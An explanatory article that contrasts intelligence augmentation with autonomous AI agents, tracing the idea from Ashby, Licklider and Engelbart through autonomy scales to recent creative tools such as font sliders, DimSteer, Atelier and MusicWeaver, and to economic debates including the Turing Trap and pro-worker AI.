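# Intelligence augmentation versus autonomous AI: the case for tools that assist human creators

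## What is the difference between augmenting a person and acting autonomously?

Intelligence augmentation is the use of computers to increase what a person can do while the person still directs and carries out the work. It is usually contrasted with automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person. For example, a spelling checker that underlines doubtful words augments the writer of a newsletter, while a program that drafts the newsletter and sends it out automates the job. The distinction dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and it has become harder to draw now that the same AI model can be used for either purpose.

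Most of these systems contain a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new text, images, code or sound. A language model is a generative model that learns from a huge number of documents to predict what text comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Software that lets a language model open files, search the web or run programs can turn it into an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a given goal without anyone approving each one. Definitions of "agent" vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares published definitions, includes a scale that reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

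Experiments, ideally randomized trials, can show whether any of these systems helps people. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool, so they can attribute a difference in results to the tool rather than to the kind of person who would choose to use it.

### Three early proposals

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) used a crane to explain amplification. The driver's effort only moves a control handle, while coal or oil supplies the energy to lift the load. An engineer sees no amplification, since no more energy comes out than goes in, but for a man on the quay with a locomotive to load, the amplification is real. Ashby thought both were right, and then argued that selection, the picking of one option out of many, can be amplified in the same indirect way.

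Ashby's worked example is a water bath whose temperature must be nudged up or down 100 times a day. Over a year that makes 36,500 choices between two options, or 36,500 bits of selection. If people can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection, and it then makes those choices correctly for a year, their selection has been amplified about 36 times. Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection, as when someone picks the right answer to a puzzle from a set of possible ones. If selection can be amplified this way, so can intellectual power. He drew this conclusion on the last page of the book's text and admitted that the closing chapters were speculative.

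A thermostat that controls the temperature of a bath is an odd way of helping someone, because once it works the person has nothing left to do. Ashby measured how much correct selection the whole system produced for each bit of human choice put into it, and this measure did not depend on whether the person stayed by the bath.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines do the routine work between decisions. He based this on a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, which he conceded was a sample of one. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone into preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of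 six experiments on the intelligibility of speech into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also wanted computers to help people work out what question to ask, which the machines of 1960 could not do because they were built for problems that somebody had already formulated.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from what he called "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation, fallen short, and left human operators to do whatever the machine could not. The people in such a system, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped". He did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That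 left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

The term "augment" comes from the engineer Douglas Engelbart. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, including to problems that had seemed insoluble. Engelbart imagined an architect designing a building on a steep hillside with the help of a computer he called the "clerk". The computer redraws the view as the architect places walls and windows. When it calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what to do about it.

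Engelbart treated a person and their tools, language, methods and training as one system, and he expected a change in one part to spread to the rest. Another of his examples is a typewriter with a stylus that copies lines from old drafts. A writer who can copy quickly can write down thoughts in any order and arrange them afterwards, which is a different way of composing. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) later applied this idea of tools that change thought to generative models. Engelbart also adopted Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier", at first as a joke. He wrote that native intelligence stays the same and that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system.

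Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces two traditions to these papers, with the computer as a colleague in Licklider's and as a tool in Engelbart's. The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. Tong describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal, but Licklider left goals and evaluation to people and gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition. Engelbart also called the computer a "clerk", which describes a worker rather than a tool.

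### Three tests, and one novelist

Licklider's division of labour suggests three questions for distinguishing augmentation from autonomy: who sets the goal, who takes each step, and who judges the result. A novelist, for example, could use the same language model in four ways.

| Use | Who sets the goal | Who takes each step | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a sentence | The novelist | The novelist, with a few words at a time from the model | The novelist, at every suggestion |
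| Criticising a draft | The novelist | The novelist, who makes every change to the text | The novelist, after reading the model's comments |
| Rewriting a chapter for approval | The novelist | The model | The novelist, once, at the end |
| Publishing chapters unattended | The novelist at the outset, then the model for each chapter | The model | Nobody, until readers see it |

Finishing sentences and criticising drafts are augmentation, and unattended publishing is automation by an agent. Rewriting the chapter falls in between, because the model automates the rewriting while the novelist sets the goal and judges the result. The model is acting as an agent if it checks the chapter against earlier ones, looks up period details and revises several times before reporting back, but not if it returns a new version in one pass.

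The goal is the weakest of the tests, because a person sets one in every row. Goals differ in how much they leave open. "Finish this sentence" leaves the model little to decide, but if the goal is to "keep a serial running that people want to read", the model has to decide almost everything, including the smaller goals.

In the criticism case the novelist types every word, but the model takes part in the evaluation, which Licklider had reserved for people. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) argues that tools should be "pre-conclusive", so that they inform a person's reasoning and leave the conclusion to that person, and "directable", so that the person chooses where, when and how the AI contributes. A list of scenes where the pace drops, with reasons, meets that standard. A mark out of ten followed by a defence of the mark is closer to what Koon calls "recommend and defend", and a novelist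 who simply obeys it has let the model make the judgement. Similarly, if the novelist approves the rewritten chapter without reading it, the case belongs in the table's fourth row rather than its third.

### Degrees of autonomy

Four cases show that no single border separates augmentation from autonomy, and engineers have long used scales instead. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and acts alone.

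*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale of automation with a separate level for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out an action entirely by itself once the user has decided on it (level 10), but only suggests an insight the user might draw from the data (level 4). Similarly, the novelist could have software collect every earlier mention of a character and upload the finished chapter without help, and still decide alone what happens in the story. Neither "highly automated" nor "barely automated" would accurately describe that arrangement as a whole.

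MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises a five-step scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) whose middle levels distinguish a system that acts once the human agrees from one that acts unless the human vetoes it. The first would hold the novelist's chapter until the novelist approved it, while the second would publish it at noon unless the novelist objected, even if the novelist was too ill to respond.

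*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role. The model, its tools, its computer and the request it receives are the same at every level. The request is to help the user find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

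- As *operator*, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report at the click of a button and completes lines of code.
- As *collaborator*, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, then divides the work, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. The user can take over any part at any time.
- As *consultant*, the user answers questions about which literature to pursue and can pause the agent or request changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly.
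- As *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs a signature on something consequential.
- As *observer*, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent delivers a finished report.

Finishing the novelist's sentences belongs at the operator level. Rewriting a chapter for the novelist's approval is near the approver level, or the consultant level if the model stops to ask what the chapter is for. Publishing without supervision comes close to the observer level, although Feng and colleagues reserve that level for agents whose users have no control except an off-switch.

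Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot. This seems right, and the example of the novelist's single model supports it. They propose measuring autonomy by having an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding human involvement each round until it reaches a pass mark. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. This method fits their claim less well, because an agent may need a person either when its developers built it to wait for one or when it fails without one, and the pass mark alone does not distinguish the two.

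Another objection to the whole idea of a ladder is that it assumes more automation means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a system can have plenty of both. Tong gives the example of a digital camera, which handles light sensing and image stabilisation by itself and leaves the photographer in close control of the picture. The two views can be reconciled, because the 2025 scale tracks how long a machine goes on without a person, which is separate from how much it does. A camera does an enormous amount of work each time the photographer presses the button, but it takes no picture until then.

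### The task, the worker and the economy

Even after settling all this, two careful people can label the same system differently because they are looking at different units of analysis. Another of Ashby's examples shows this, though he used it for a different purpose. Twenty men must keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may be unable to adjust every control by hand, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and maintain air-conditioning machines instead.

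Automatic controls automate the task of adjusting each room, since no person does it any more. They augment the mechanics, each of whom now keeps 100 rooms in order. They also reduce the number of mechanics needed. If a mechanic working by hand could manage ten rooms, to take a hypothetical figure, the building would need 200 mechanics instead of the 20 it employs. By definition, augmentation requires that the person still does the work, which is true of the mechanics if their work is keeping the building comfortable, but not if it is turning the dials.

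The mechanic's job also differs from the dial-turner's. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Licklider wrote that any man-made system is meant to help somebody, but that person may be outside the system while machines replace the operators inside it. The unattended serial helps the readers who enjoy it in this way, but it may not help the novelist, if one is still involved.

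The number of workers needed is the amount of output people want divided by the output of each worker, so it can't be determined by examining the tool alone. A publisher who wants 100 chapters a month from novelists who write two each needs 50 novelists. If a tool doubles their pace, the publisher needs 25, unless cheaper chapters raise demand to 200, in which case all 50 stay. The tool augments each novelist equally in both cases. Economists classify technologies by their effect on the demand for labour, so they can call a tool labour-saving even when its users correctly call it an assistant.

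## How can a generative model work as a creator's instrument?

A type designer who needs a bold version of a new font can ask a computer to produce it, as someone might ask for the best move in a game of Go. Carter and Nielsen call this cognitive outsourcing. The designer could instead use a control for boldness, try it on different letters, and gradually learn to think about letters in terms of what the control does. They call this cognitive transformation, because it changes the operations a person can think with.

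Carter and Nielsen argued that generative models could give people new operations to think with, and they considered this a more profound kind of augmentation than outsourcing. Their everyday example is Photoshop. Its regular users have thoughts like "apply the clone stamp to that layer", which were impossible before somebody invented clone stamps and layers. Algebra had a similar effect on a much larger scale. In 1637 Descartes published a way to translate between geometric ideas and equations, and anyone who learns it can use either kind of reasoning on a problem about curves.

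Transformation, a change in how someone thinks, is a stricter standard than augmentation. A spelling checker augments a writer but gives them few new ways to think. Transformation is also harder to check, because it might take months to show, whereas a tool can save time on the first day.

### The font tool

The main example in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* is a tool for varying fonts. Each letter is an image of 64 by 64 pixels, so describing it directly takes 4,096 numbers. The generative model behind the tool uses only 40, which give the letter's position in the model's latent space, the set of compact descriptions from which it produces outputs. Changing these numbers changes the letter the model draws. The model learned to compress letters this way from more than 50,000 fonts, and it can also draw fonts that were not among them.

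There is no reason for any single one of the 40 numbers to control boldness. The tool instead finds boldness as a direction through the space:

1. Someone picks a group of bold fonts, and the tool averages their latent numbers.
2. The tool does the same for a group of fonts that are not bold.
3. It subtracts the second average from the first. Carter and Nielsen call the result the "bolding vector".
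4. It adds part of the bolding vector to the latent numbers of the designer's own letter, and the model draws whatever letter lies at the new position. The more it adds, the bolder the letter.

With two latent numbers instead of 40, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose the bold examples are at (2, 0) and (4, 2), which average to (3, 1), and the regular ones are at (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (1, 2). The bolding vector is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). The designer's letter is at (0, 4). Adding half the vector gives (0, 4) + (1, −0.5) = (1, 3.5), from which the model draws a somewhat bolder letter. Adding all of it gives (2, 3), which is bolder still, and subtracting half gives (−1, 4.5), which is lighter than the original. (The real tool uses a slightly more complicated kind of addition, because its model keeps all latent vectors the same length.)

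The averaging matters because bold fonts also differ from one another in traits such as width and slant. If both groups are varied enough, those differences roughly cancel out and mostly boldness remains.

A simpler program could make a letter bolder by adding pixels all around its edges, but the result would look wrong because professional bold fonts follow rules that type designers developed over a long time. In Carter and Nielsen's Georgia example, the left stroke barely changes, while the right stroke grows a lot, but only on one side. The enclosed space at the top of a capital A stays open because the bar moves down and the inner parts of the strokes thicken more slowly than the outer parts. The font tool's model learned these rules from examples without anyone programming them in, and a person who has never heard of them can apply them by moving a slider.

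Users can also make their own controls. If they drag five to ten sans-serif fonts into one box and five to ten serif fonts into another, the tool computes a serif control from them. This seems like the best argument for calling the tool an instrument, because users decide what the control does and don't need a programmer to build it.

The tool is weaker at changing how people think. Someone can move the boldness slider for years without noticing the rule about enclosed space, because the rule stays implicit in the model. Carter and Nielsen admit this and say the interface would be better if it showed users the principles it relies on.

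### Sketching as a constraint

Users can also explore a latent space by drawing. In 2016 Zhu and colleagues built an image editor around a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They trained it on 50,000 pictures of shoes from the shopping site Zappos. The user roughly sketches a sole or some laces, and the program redraws the whole shoe to fit. In another version, trained on landscapes, the user can add a patch of green for grass and a line for the outline of a mountain.

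Each stroke works as a constraint. The current picture corresponds to one point in latent space, and a line in the shape of a mountain picks out all the points whose pictures match that line. There may be a great many of them. The program looks for one near the current point, so that the picture does not change too much, by making this total as small as possible:

*mismatch with the strokes + distance moved from the current point*

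To continue the toy example, suppose the current picture is at (0, 4), and a picture matches the stroke exactly when its first number is 2. The nearest exact match is (2, 4). But if the program squares the distance to an exact match and the distance from the current picture, and gives them equal weight, it stops at (1, 4), because moving further would increase the second term more than it reduced the first. Giving more weight to the stroke would bring the picture closer to what the user drew, but would also change it more.

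A small movement through latent space can affect every part of the picture. When the user fills in the sole of a shoe, the model also makes the whole shoe narrower and sleeker, adds black piping above the sole, and spreads red over the upper. This is a great help to people who can't draw shoes, but it presumably annoys skilled users who only wanted to change the sole.

### Where the methods break

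The font tool has visible flaws. Towards the far end of the bolding slider, the letters' edges become rough and the serifs begin to disappear. Many of the fonts the model draws have no tail on the capital Q. Carter and Nielsen expected better models to reduce these artifacts, and noted that Zhu and colleagues' blurry shoes came from a model that was already out of date in 2017.

A better model would not necessarily fix the smile control. White, who experimented with similar arithmetic on faces, pointed out that adding a "smile vector" in some models also makes faces look more feminine. More women than men were smiling in the training data, and subtraction picks up every average difference between two groups of examples. If, hypothetically, 70 per cent of the smiling faces are women and only 40 per cent of the others are, the smile vector will contain a shift towards women's faces as well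 as a smile. Choosing examples with the same share of women in both groups should remove most of that shift. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and Carter and Nielsen did not know how to ensure that an audit would find every bias of this kind.

It is also unclear why one vector should work for every font. Type designers embolden serif and sans-serif letters by quite different rules, so the right displacement probably differs between them. Carter and Nielsen suggested training another model on pairs of regular and bold fonts to predict a suitable displacement for each new font. They thought attribute vectors, the general name for the bolding vector and others like it, were unlikely to last.

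### Controls and prompts

Most people now use generative models by typing a prompt and receiving a finished song, picture or page. To fix something, they have to describe the problem and ask again, and the next version may change parts they liked. *MusicWeaver* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025) describes a composer who wants to replace a verse with a chorus and may have to regenerate the entire piece.

Prompts have a big advantage over sliders because a person can ask for anything. Prompting doesn't have to lead to outsourcing, since an illustrator who goes through 20 versions and rejects 19 for definite reasons is judging the work throughout. It differs most from direct control when someone accepts the first result. *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art* concludes that taking away meaningful choices may reduce people's sense of agency and creative flow,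 and recommends local editing, version histories and side-by-side comparison. It doesn't find one level of automation that is best for everybody.

*Agency plus Automation* (Heer, 2019) describes how to design tools that combine user control with automated help. Heer argues that the long focus on purely automated methods neglects a promising area of design, in which computers enrich people's intellectual work. Automation can be inaccurate or biased, and it can make people less engaged. People working by hand also make mistakes, struggle with large amounts of material, and fixate on whatever part of it they can see. Heer proposes building tools around a shared representation, a description of the task that both the person and the program can work on, and adding models that predict what the person might want to do next.

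In Data Wrangler, a program for cleaning up messy tables, a user might highlight the area code in one phone number. The program then predicts which operations the user might want, such as extracting the area code from every row, and previews the results. The user picks an operation, adjusts it if necessary and confirms it. The shared representation is a small programming language. Every operation is a statement in that language, so the user can reuse it on other data.

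The results of this approach were good on the whole, with some complaints. Heer (2021), in *Agency + Automation*, a set of slides, summarises three cases:

- Data Wrangler reduced the time people needed to specify their changes. Its suggestions were good at jobs that people found hard, such as reshaping tables, and people were better at writing arbitrary formulas. Users liked suggestions that responded to something they had done, but often ignored the ones that arrived unasked.
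- Voyager recommends charts related to the one an analyst is looking at. Its users saw over four times as many combinations of variables as users of existing tools, and interacted with over twice as many. One of them called the recommendations "so good", but worried about starting to think less.
- An interactive translation system offered professional translators phrases that adapted to what they typed. They worked slightly more slowly than when they corrected a complete machine translation, but produced better translations. They also entered over 99 per cent of the characters through the system's aids, and one complained that machine translation was "putting words in [my] head".

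The translation case is the most useful for creative work because it compares a tool that helps at each phrase with one that provides a finished draft. Translators took slightly longer with phrase-by-phrase help but produced better translations. However, the experiments date from 2013 and 2014, when machine translation was far worse, so starting from a finished draft might well work better today.

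### Recent tools for writing, images and music

By Heer's standard, 40 unlabelled numbers are a poor shared representation because only the model can use them. Attribute vectors help by attaching names that people understand to a few directions. Tools from 2025 and 2026 do this in other ways, with much more capable models.

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built sliders for adjusting a language model's writing. As the model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that affect which words come next. DimSteer has the model answer the same prompt 30 times and finds the directions in which the activations differ most between answers. A second model then compares texts from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a name. For a description of a thunderstorm, the sliders were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance". Moving a slider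 adds some of its direction to the activations as the model rewrites the text.

A writer who wants a different slider can type in a quality, and DimSteer will build a slider for it. DimSteer has the model write with and without that quality, then takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Carter and Nielsen's bolding vector uses essentially the same arithmetic, which has lasted longer than they expected.

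Sixteen people revised five short texts both with the sliders and by prompting the same model. They averaged 3.22 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.72 with prompts, and 14 of the 16 said the sliders took less effort. They thought they did about equally well with both. All 16 said the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One, who wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable, said of the "Dissonance" slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". The slider is fairly close to what Carter and Nielsen meant by a new operation to think with, although nobody checked whether the participants kept thinking about dissonance afterwards.

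However, only nine of the 16 participants felt more in control with the sliders, and they split eight to eight on which interface they would use for their own writing. The experiment probably made the sliders look worse than they are, because participants were told to rely on them and several wanted to combine them with prompts. Like the smile control, the sliders also seemed to change more than they should at times. Participants gave a median answer of 4.5 on a seven-point scale when asked whether each slider changed only what its label described. Since no independent judges compared the finished texts, it isn't clear whether saving time made the writing worse.

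*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) describes Atelier, an image editor that takes a different approach. Its AI looks at the photograph, reads a request such as "make the leaves pop", and picks suitable controls from the ones an ordinary photo editor already has. It doesn't draw anything, except in a separate feature for filling in new content. For the leaves, it offers two controls, "Leaf contrast" and "Crisp detail". Raising "Leaf contrast" from 100 to 128 raises the contrast setting from 20 to 49 and the whites from 8 to 41, and lowers the blacks from −12 to −44. The user can open the control to see and change any of those settings. Once the user has set one by hand, the main control no longer changes it.

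Twelve experienced image editors each edited one photograph with these AI-composed controls and another without them. Eleven preferred having the controls, and none preferred working without them. With the controls, they changed settings by hand about 26 times a minute, compared with 11 without them, and spent about the same time on the task. On average, they accepted only 35 per cent of the AI's proposals unchanged. Yet six felt more in control without the AI, and only three with it. One participant asked for a green boat and could not get it, and in interviews participants had little idea why the AI had chosen particular controls and values.

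Users who made more adjustments per minute could have been exploring more or repairing more, and the counts don't distinguish between the two. Either way, they were clearly not leaving the job to the model.

MusicWeaver, the music system of Wang and colleagues, comes closest to Heer's shared representation. It first writes a plan of the piece that lists the sections, shows which of them share a musical theme, and sets the harmony, groove, energy and density of each bar. The user edits the plan by replacing, inserting or deleting a section, changing which theme it uses, or altering the settings of particular bars. The model then regenerates only the affected bars in many small steps, and after each step the program restores the original latent values everywhere else. The rest of the song therefore stays the same through repeated revisions, apart from a short transition at each edge of the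 edited bars.

Twenty people with some musical background revised clips with either MusicWeaver or a system that took written instructions. With MusicWeaver, they needed an average of 1.8 attempts and 97 seconds, compared with 3.4 attempts and 181 seconds with the other system. They rated MusicWeaver's controllability at 81.2 out of 100 and the other system's at 63.5. MusicWeaver's plan helps most with structure. On an automatic score for how accurately an edit follows its instruction and stays within the intended part of the clip, MusicWeaver did better than three older editors at inserting a bridge, but slightly worse than all three at changing the harmony of a few bars (73.8, against 74.1 to 75.3).

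MusicWeaver also accepts written instructions. A language model translates them into edits to the plan, which the user can see before the system generates any new music. Written instructions and controls can therefore work together, because the instructions change something the user can inspect and correct.

Users felt more in control with MusicWeaver, about the same with DimSteer and less in control with Atelier. This must be partly because the studies used different baselines. They compared MusicWeaver and DimSteer with written instructions, but compared Atelier with the same photo editor operated by hand, which is hard to beat on control. It might also matter that MusicWeaver's users chose which bars to change, while Atelier's AI chose which controls to offer.

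*Smorph* (Chu, Flores García and colleagues, 2026) presents a musical instrument built on a generative model. The musician describes four sounds in words or supplies them as recordings, and these are placed at the corners of a square pad. Moving a cursor across the pad blends them, while a keyboard plays the notes. The model is too slow to respond to a performer directly, so it prepares a grid of 25 sounds in advance and the software fades between neighbouring ones. The model can keep the pitch or the pattern of loudness fixed while the character of the sound changes, for example from brass to strings. In tests on sound effects, Smorph kept the original pattern of loudness much better than a method without this constraint, but moved less far towards the target sound. Musicians who tried it in an exploratory study found it expressive and playable.

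### Do these tools confine their users?

Zhu and colleagues wanted to stop people from "falling off" the range of natural images, so that an amateur's edit would still look realistic. The same constraint could also limit users to familiar images. If a model has only learned from existing fonts, shoes and songs, its controls might only lead to clichés.

Carter and Nielsen reply by separating two kinds of creative work, though they admit the division is too simple. A font designer mostly recombines the best existing practices with skill and judgement, so a tool full of existing practices is very useful. Artists such as Monet and Picasso broke with existing principles and developed new ones. Carter and Nielsen concede that a perfectly trained GAN cannot directly generate an image based on a fundamentally new principle, because it reproduces the distribution of its training data.

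Carter and Nielsen see several ways around this. Artists such as Mario Klingemann and Mike Tyka were already making interesting work with imperfect GANs. An interface could include operations that deliberately take the user outside the latent space or into its less probable regions. The user can also supply an unusual input. Isola and colleagues' pix2pix, which has no latent space, turns outlines into pictures, and when somebody gave it a spiral instead of the outline of a cat, it produced a spiral cat. A sufficiently powerful model might also learn principles that no person has discovered. Carter and Nielsen ask whether someone exploring a model of all painting up to the eve of cubism could find cubism there, though they thought this was beyond the models of 2017.

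The argument from imperfect models is more convincing than it sounds. At the far end of the bolding slider, the serifs dissolve, which is a defect for a designer who needs a bold Georgia, but another designer might see the beginnings of a new typeface. The model draws the same letter for both, so the discovery depends on a person recognising it. The cubism argument is weaker. Even if cubism were somewhere in the latent space, it would be surrounded by an enormous number of unwanted pictures, and a painter would still need a reason to choose it.

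In their reply, Carter and Nielsen focus on what a tool makes possible and say less about what it makes likely. All of Atelier's ordinary controls are always available, so its suggestions rule nothing out. Even so, one participant admitted to being "more likely to accept those suggestions if they fit the project". Another felt that a brief glimpse of the AI's idea was enough to influence the result, and wanted to be able to switch the AI off completely. A third got "a little hooked" on the suggestions and reported feeling more creative while thinking less. These remarks come from a few people after a short session, and experiments that measure the originality and variety of finished work are a better test of whether this influence matters.

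## Why do some researchers say augmentation is undervalued, and are they right?

Several economists and computer scientists think the AI industry puts too much effort into replacing people and too little into helping them. They usually claim that augmentation gets too little money and talent, that it would create more value than automation, and that it would spread income more evenly. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, augmentation might get little money because it isn't worth much, or it might create enormous value that goes mostly to people who are already rich.

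### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a machine counts as intelligent if people can't distinguish its answers from a human's. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that imitating people has been a goal of thousands of researchers and companies ever since, and that too much of it is dangerous. His argument has four premises:

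1. The better machines imitate what people can do, the more easily they replace workers.
2. Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power, both over their pay and in politics.
3. Augmentation creates more value than imitation, because it leads to new goods and services instead of cheaper versions of old ones.
4. Technologists, executives and policymakers all have stronger incentives to automate than are good for society.

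Brynjolfsson concludes that an economy left to itself will automate too much and concentrate wealth and power until most people have too little influence to change the outcome. He calls this the Turing Trap. He wants to remove the excess incentives to automate rather than slow the technology down.

A machine that can do a task as well as a worker is, almost by definition, a substitute for the worker in that task. Whether the worker's pay then falls is an empirical question, and so are the claims about value and incentives. Calling the incentives *excessive* also involves a value judgement, because it depends on how much weight one gives harm to people outside the company, such as the neighbours of workers who lose their jobs.

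Brynjolfsson accepts that taxing the owners of the machines and sharing out the money could work in principle, but he worries that people the economy no longer needed would be in a weak position if those in control later changed their minds. This worry is harder to test than the one about wages, since no fully automated economy exists.

Technologists like copying human abilities because people can already do the task, which proves it is possible. A professor can also give such a project to a graduate student without having to think of something that neither people nor machines have done. Executives can automate one task, measure the savings, and leave the rest of the business alone. American policymakers tax labour income more heavily than capital income. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make a billion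 dollars in profit with AI, but one employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody, the second produces much less tax because it pays no wages.

Brynjolfsson supports his claim about value by imagining that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

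This is a good argument that new things are worth more than cheap copies of old things, but it doesn't show that augmentation is worth more than automation. One of Brynjolfsson's examples of AI that goes beyond imitation is a chess program whose play Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, called "chess from another dimension". That program plays without human help. Similarly, an AI that invented medicines by itself would create new goods without augmenting any chemist. The argument depends on people remaining useful for doing new things, so it becomes weaker as AI gets better at doing them alone.

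### Benchmarks and research incentives

AI researchers usually measure success with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. When Carter and Nielsen presented their font tool in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, they complained that such work doesn't beat a benchmark or a Go champion. It should be judged by whether it helps people think and create in new ways, which is subjective and hard to measure. They didn't know where researchers should publish this work or what standards should apply to it, though they expected a community to settle these questions within a few years.

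Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together and receive a joint score. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a summary of the project, expresses the score as a function:

*Y = f(K, L)*

*Y* is the team's score, *K* is the amount of computing or text the AI may use, and *L* is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting *K* to zero gives the person's score without AI, and setting *L* to zero gives the AI's score alone. Researchers can also calculate how much each extra minute of human time improves the score.

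Testing models together with people might change which model looks best. Suppose programmers working alone score 40 out of 100 on a set of problems. Model A scores 70 alone and 80 with a programmer. Model B scores 75 alone but only 72 with a programmer, because its explanations are confusing and people talk it out of correct answers. An ordinary benchmark, which tests models alone, would rank B first, but a company that intends to keep its programmers should choose A.

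*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that maximising an AI's accuracy can make the human-AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict what a very complex model will do. Kulveit and colleagues add that ordinary benchmarks mostly reward confident answers and rarely reward a model for asking a clarifying question, adapting to a particular user or teaching somebody.

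The obvious objection is that testing human-AI teams is slow and expensive. A program can run a benchmark overnight, whereas researchers studying human-AI teams have to recruit people, get ethical approval and wait for participants to finish. The results are also noisier because people vary in skill, motivation and especially how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing models alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when the models are close to release. They admit that simulated users probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion and bias.

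For a first benchmark, they suggest using real problems from open-source software projects. Programmers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and hands over its results. The AI would also work alone. The programmers would take a test without AI before and after, to show whether they had learned anything.

Benchmarks like this are starting to appear. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people, AI and human-AI teams on coding problems. Of the 15 best performers, 12 reported relying on the AI for high-level help, and logs showed that the best performers worked out better approaches with it. A single team score may still miss how much people trust the system. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on the labour market, cites research by Honeycutt and colleagues, who found that letting people give feedback to a system can reduce their trust in it even when its accuracy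 improves.

The case for testing how well people and models work together is strong, because a model's solo score doesn't measure this. It is less clear that solo benchmarks cause much of the automation in the economy. Even if every laboratory published team scores, a customer who wanted to cut payroll would still want a model that works alone.

### What is "pro-worker" AI?

MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a more detailed economic case in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

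Expertise earns high pay only if it is necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in America the guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. The main reason is that almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

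Acemoglu and colleagues divide technological change into five kinds, mostly with examples from electrical work:

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: improves workers at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: improves existing machines | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
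| Automating: takes over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A pulse oximeter, with which a technician can measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: produces a need for new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

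Better tools don't necessarily raise pay, because the price of the work can fall. Suppose an electrician installs 10 cables a day at $20 each, and a new tool makes it possible to install 15. If competition lowers the price to $16, the electrician takes in $240 a day instead of $200. If it lowers the price to $12, the electrician takes in only $180. A technology that creates new tasks avoids this problem because it produces demand for expertise that few people have yet. It also increases the share of work done by people rather than machines, which raises labour's share of income.

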